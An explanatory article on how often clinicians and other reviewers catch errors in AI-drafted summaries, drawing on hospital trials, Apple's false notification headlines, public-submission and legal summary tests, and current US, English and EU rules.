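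A randomised trial in a children's emergency department, released as a preprint in October 2026, measured some of the faults that doctors missed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from a standard template or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

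| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

These numbers are small and come from one hospital, but a gap as large as 82% to 27% is unlikely to be due to chance. An unsupported addition puts something in the draft that the doctor doesn't remember, such as a follow-up appointment, whereas a wrong expansion replaces an abbreviation that is in the notes. In an invented example, a nurse writes "RA" for "room air" and the model writes "rheumatoid arthritis", so a doctor who glances back at the notes will find "RA" there. The expansion also reads more smoothly than the abbreviation did.

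Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But with only 58 AI-drafted records, the rate of serious errors in such records could be as high as about 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The number of errors that reach readers is

summaries × errors per summary × (1 − share caught)

An invented example shows why the last term matters. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year replaces its old tool with one that rarely makes a mistake. Doctors had learned to distrust the old tool and read its drafts closely, but the new tool is usually right, so they skim.

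| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors per summary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share caught | 80% | 20% |
| Errors that reach readers | 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 400 | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 400 |

The new model makes a quarter as many errors, but readers are no safer. A benchmark of the models would correctly show a large improvement even though a study of the signed records would correctly find none, because the two measure different things.

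The share of errors caught also varies by type, which affects what developers should fix first. In the paediatric trial, doctors missed 20 errors, of which 16 were wrong abbreviations and four were unsupported additions. Eliminating wrong abbreviations would therefore have prevented more of the missed errors, but developers could not have learned this from the model's hallucination rate, because the two types were equally common in the drafts.

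There is a real risk that clinicians will skim a model's draft. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had residents edit drafts for 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health. The residents changed an average of 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior physicians still found more false statements in the model's summaries. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* links this to automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine-written text and overlook its mistakes.

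The study can't establish that bias was the cause. The model's summaries were at least as complete, concise and coherent as the physicians', so they may have needed fewer changes of other kinds. The residents also worked under artificial time limits, and the research team included staff of Epic, whose record system contains the tool. Still, light editing can mean either that the draft was good or that the editor didn't look hard, which matters for hospitals that use the amount of editing to judge quality.

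Editing can also make a summary worse. In a South Korean study, six emergency physicians each wrote notes for 50 cases, then edited a model's drafts an hour later. JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, reports that the edited drafts scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, which was higher than the physicians' own notes (4.03) but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34). The physicians had presumably cut details that the judges would have kept. For correctness, the edited drafts scored 4.38, against 4.20 for the physicians' own notes. The loss of completeness from editing is small, but the formula above leaves it out because it is based on the assumption that reviewers only remove errors.

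Sometimes researchers can't tell how much the human contributed. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes a tool used in a 290-bed hospital in Japan, where therapists checked the output and a spreadsheet program copied it into the record. The vendor did not disclose which model the tool used or how it was configured. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the model, the therapists' checks and the surrounding software. An error rate from such a study measures the hospital's whole procedure, so another hospital that bought the same tool but gave its staff less time to check the output should expect a different rate.

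Time to check drafts is likely to be the hardest thing to protect. HealthDay cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users of AI scribes saved more than half an hour a day after a year. It also quotes Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, who has to correct his scribe's notes and worries that managers will use the expected time savings to schedule more patients. If they did, clinicians would have more drafts to check and less time for each.

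### False headlines on the iPhone

In late 2024 Apple's phones began using a language model to condense notifications, often combining several from one app into a line or two, with no one reviewing the news summaries. In December the BBC complained to Apple about a summary, displayed under the BBC's name, stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a US health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. In January 2025 another summary stated that Luke Littler had won the darts world championship before he had played the final. An earlier summary of *New York Times* alerts stated that Israel's prime minister had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest.

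These are clear hallucinations, and anyone who opened the original alert could see them. They also show how a severe length limit can lead to false summaries. An alert already summarises an article, so most of its words matter. Taking "warrant" out of a headline about an arrest warrant leaves a sentence that the source doesn't entail, much as dropping "mild" changes a claim about patients with asthma. The model followed the instructions from Apple's software, in that it produced a very short text on the right subject.

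Apple first promised to make it clearer which notifications were summaries. In mid-January 2025, in a test version of iOS 18.3, it switched summaries off for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining ones in italics. Apple brought news summaries back as an option in iOS 26 later that year, with a warning that they might change the meaning of a headline. The warning leaves readers to check the summaries, but they are the people least likely to do so, because the summaries are meant to save them from opening the alerts.

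The false headlines were serious enough to justify the change, but we can't calculate a hallucination rate from them because Apple did not publish how many news summaries its phones produced. If they produced ten million and 1% were false, the press reported only a handful of 100,000 false summaries. A much lower error rate could have led to the same number of reports. Errors are also more likely to become known when they reach people who can recognise them. A false report of a famous suspect's suicide reaches thousands of people who know it is false, but an alert about a local council with a wrong date may not reach anyone who knows the correct one.

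### Public submissions and legal documents

Blind trials can provide a comparison between human and model summaries, which incidents lack. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, tested whether a model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into the audit and consultancy industry. Its staff and Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, each summarised five submissions. ASIC asked for summaries showing where each submission mentioned ASIC, what the submission recommended and whether it called for more regulation, with page references.

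Five assessors scored the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The human summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's 35 (47%). The assessors complained that the model's summaries missed nuance and context, included irrelevant material and sometimes got things wrong. They thought such summaries might create more work, because someone would have to go back to the submission anyway.

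Much of the score measured instruction-following and omissions rather than false statements. A summary that accurately described a submission's general argument but missed its two references to ASIC would score badly. This is the right way to score for a regulator, but it means the 47% score does not measure faithfulness. The trial also used only five submissions, three of the five assessors suspected they were reading a model's work, and Llama 2 is now obsolete. The design is still useful because any office could repeat it with its own documents and a current model.

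Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published a comparison of lawyers and AI products in February 2025. On summarising legal documents, the best product, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, scored 77.2%, while a group of lawyers scored 50.3%. Answers were scored against what the participating law firms considered a good response. This method mostly rewards covering the expected points, which software can do without getting tired, and it doesn't produce a separate rate of false statements. The test also used prepared tasks rather than summaries that clients relied on.

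The two results don't contradict each other. The ASIC trial used a general model that was already behind the best available at the time, while Vals AI tested commercial products a year later. Neither measured how often a summary of a contract or an annual report contains a false statement that would change a decision, which is what a court or an investor would want to know. A lawyer can't infer that rate from medical studies either, because a contract's meaning may depend on one exception in a long clause, and a reviewer who hasn't read the clause can't notice that the summary omits the exception.

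### Estimating the errors that nobody noticed

HealthDay reports that Abridge, which makes Kaiser Permanente's scribe, monitors the tool by tracking clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. This feedback helps identify common complaints, but it can't be turned into an error rate. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries as positive and 75 as negative. They commented on summaries being too long, repetitive or slow to appear, as well as on missing or false information, so some of the 75 may have contained no errors. Physicians may also have missed errors in summaries they rated as positive.

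Two independent reviewers can give a rough estimate of what both overlooked. Suppose the first finds 30 errors in a set of summaries and the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 20 errors, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, there must be about 50 in total:

total ≈ 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In the paediatric trial, doctors caught most additions but few abbreviations, which suggests that the second assumption is wrong. If both reviewers tend to miss the same kind of error, the estimate will be too low.

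A hospital could also plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many its doctors correct. This measures the share caught directly, and the planted errors can include omissions, which none of the catch rates above cover. Doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result would be an upper limit. Checking a random sample of signed records against the full notes avoids this problem but costs far more, because it requires paying experienced clinicians.

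### What regulators require

Regulators mostly ask who is responsible for a summary and what the developer has documented. None of the rules below sets a maximum hallucination rate.

The US government is cutting back its transparency rules for electronic health record systems, which are certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes some certification requirements. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and the effective date for most of it as 28 December 2026. Developers of certified systems will no longer have to supply "source attributes" (details of how a decision-support tool was developed and tested) or meet the risk-management requirements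 for predictive tools. ONC dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to drop 34.

The change may have little effect on summaries. The old requirements called for information about a tool but did not test its accuracy. They covered decision support, which Epic's chart summary tool does not provide, according to its trial registration. Federal officials also argued that few clinicians had looked at the information. HealthDay reports that the American Hospital Association objected to the change and called the information critical to trust in AI tools and to patient safety. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends* notes that Epic has promised to keep supplying such documents voluntarily.

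Developers of predictive tools still have other duties. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, where they apply, the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It isn't settled whether the FDA or ONC should oversee AI tools in healthcare, though a draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would clarify this. In May 2026 Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, told reporters that there was "currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribe software at the federal level, and the October rule doesn't add one.

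England treats some of the same software as a medical device. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to qualify, and then needs at least Class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The supplier and the organisation using the product must both assess the clinical risks, and clinicians must review the output. However, the manufacturers of most Class I devices declare compliance themselves, and no outside body checks the claim.

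Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an independent body. Whether a summarising tool is covered depends on what its maker says it is for, so a vendor that describes its product as an aid to paperwork may avoid the assessment, even if doctors use the summaries to decide on treatment. The AI Act's additional duties for AI in medical devices that need such an assessment do not apply yet.

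The AI Act also covers news. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for this requirement. Organisations are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption relies on reviewers to catch the model's errors, but it does not require publishers to measure how often they do.
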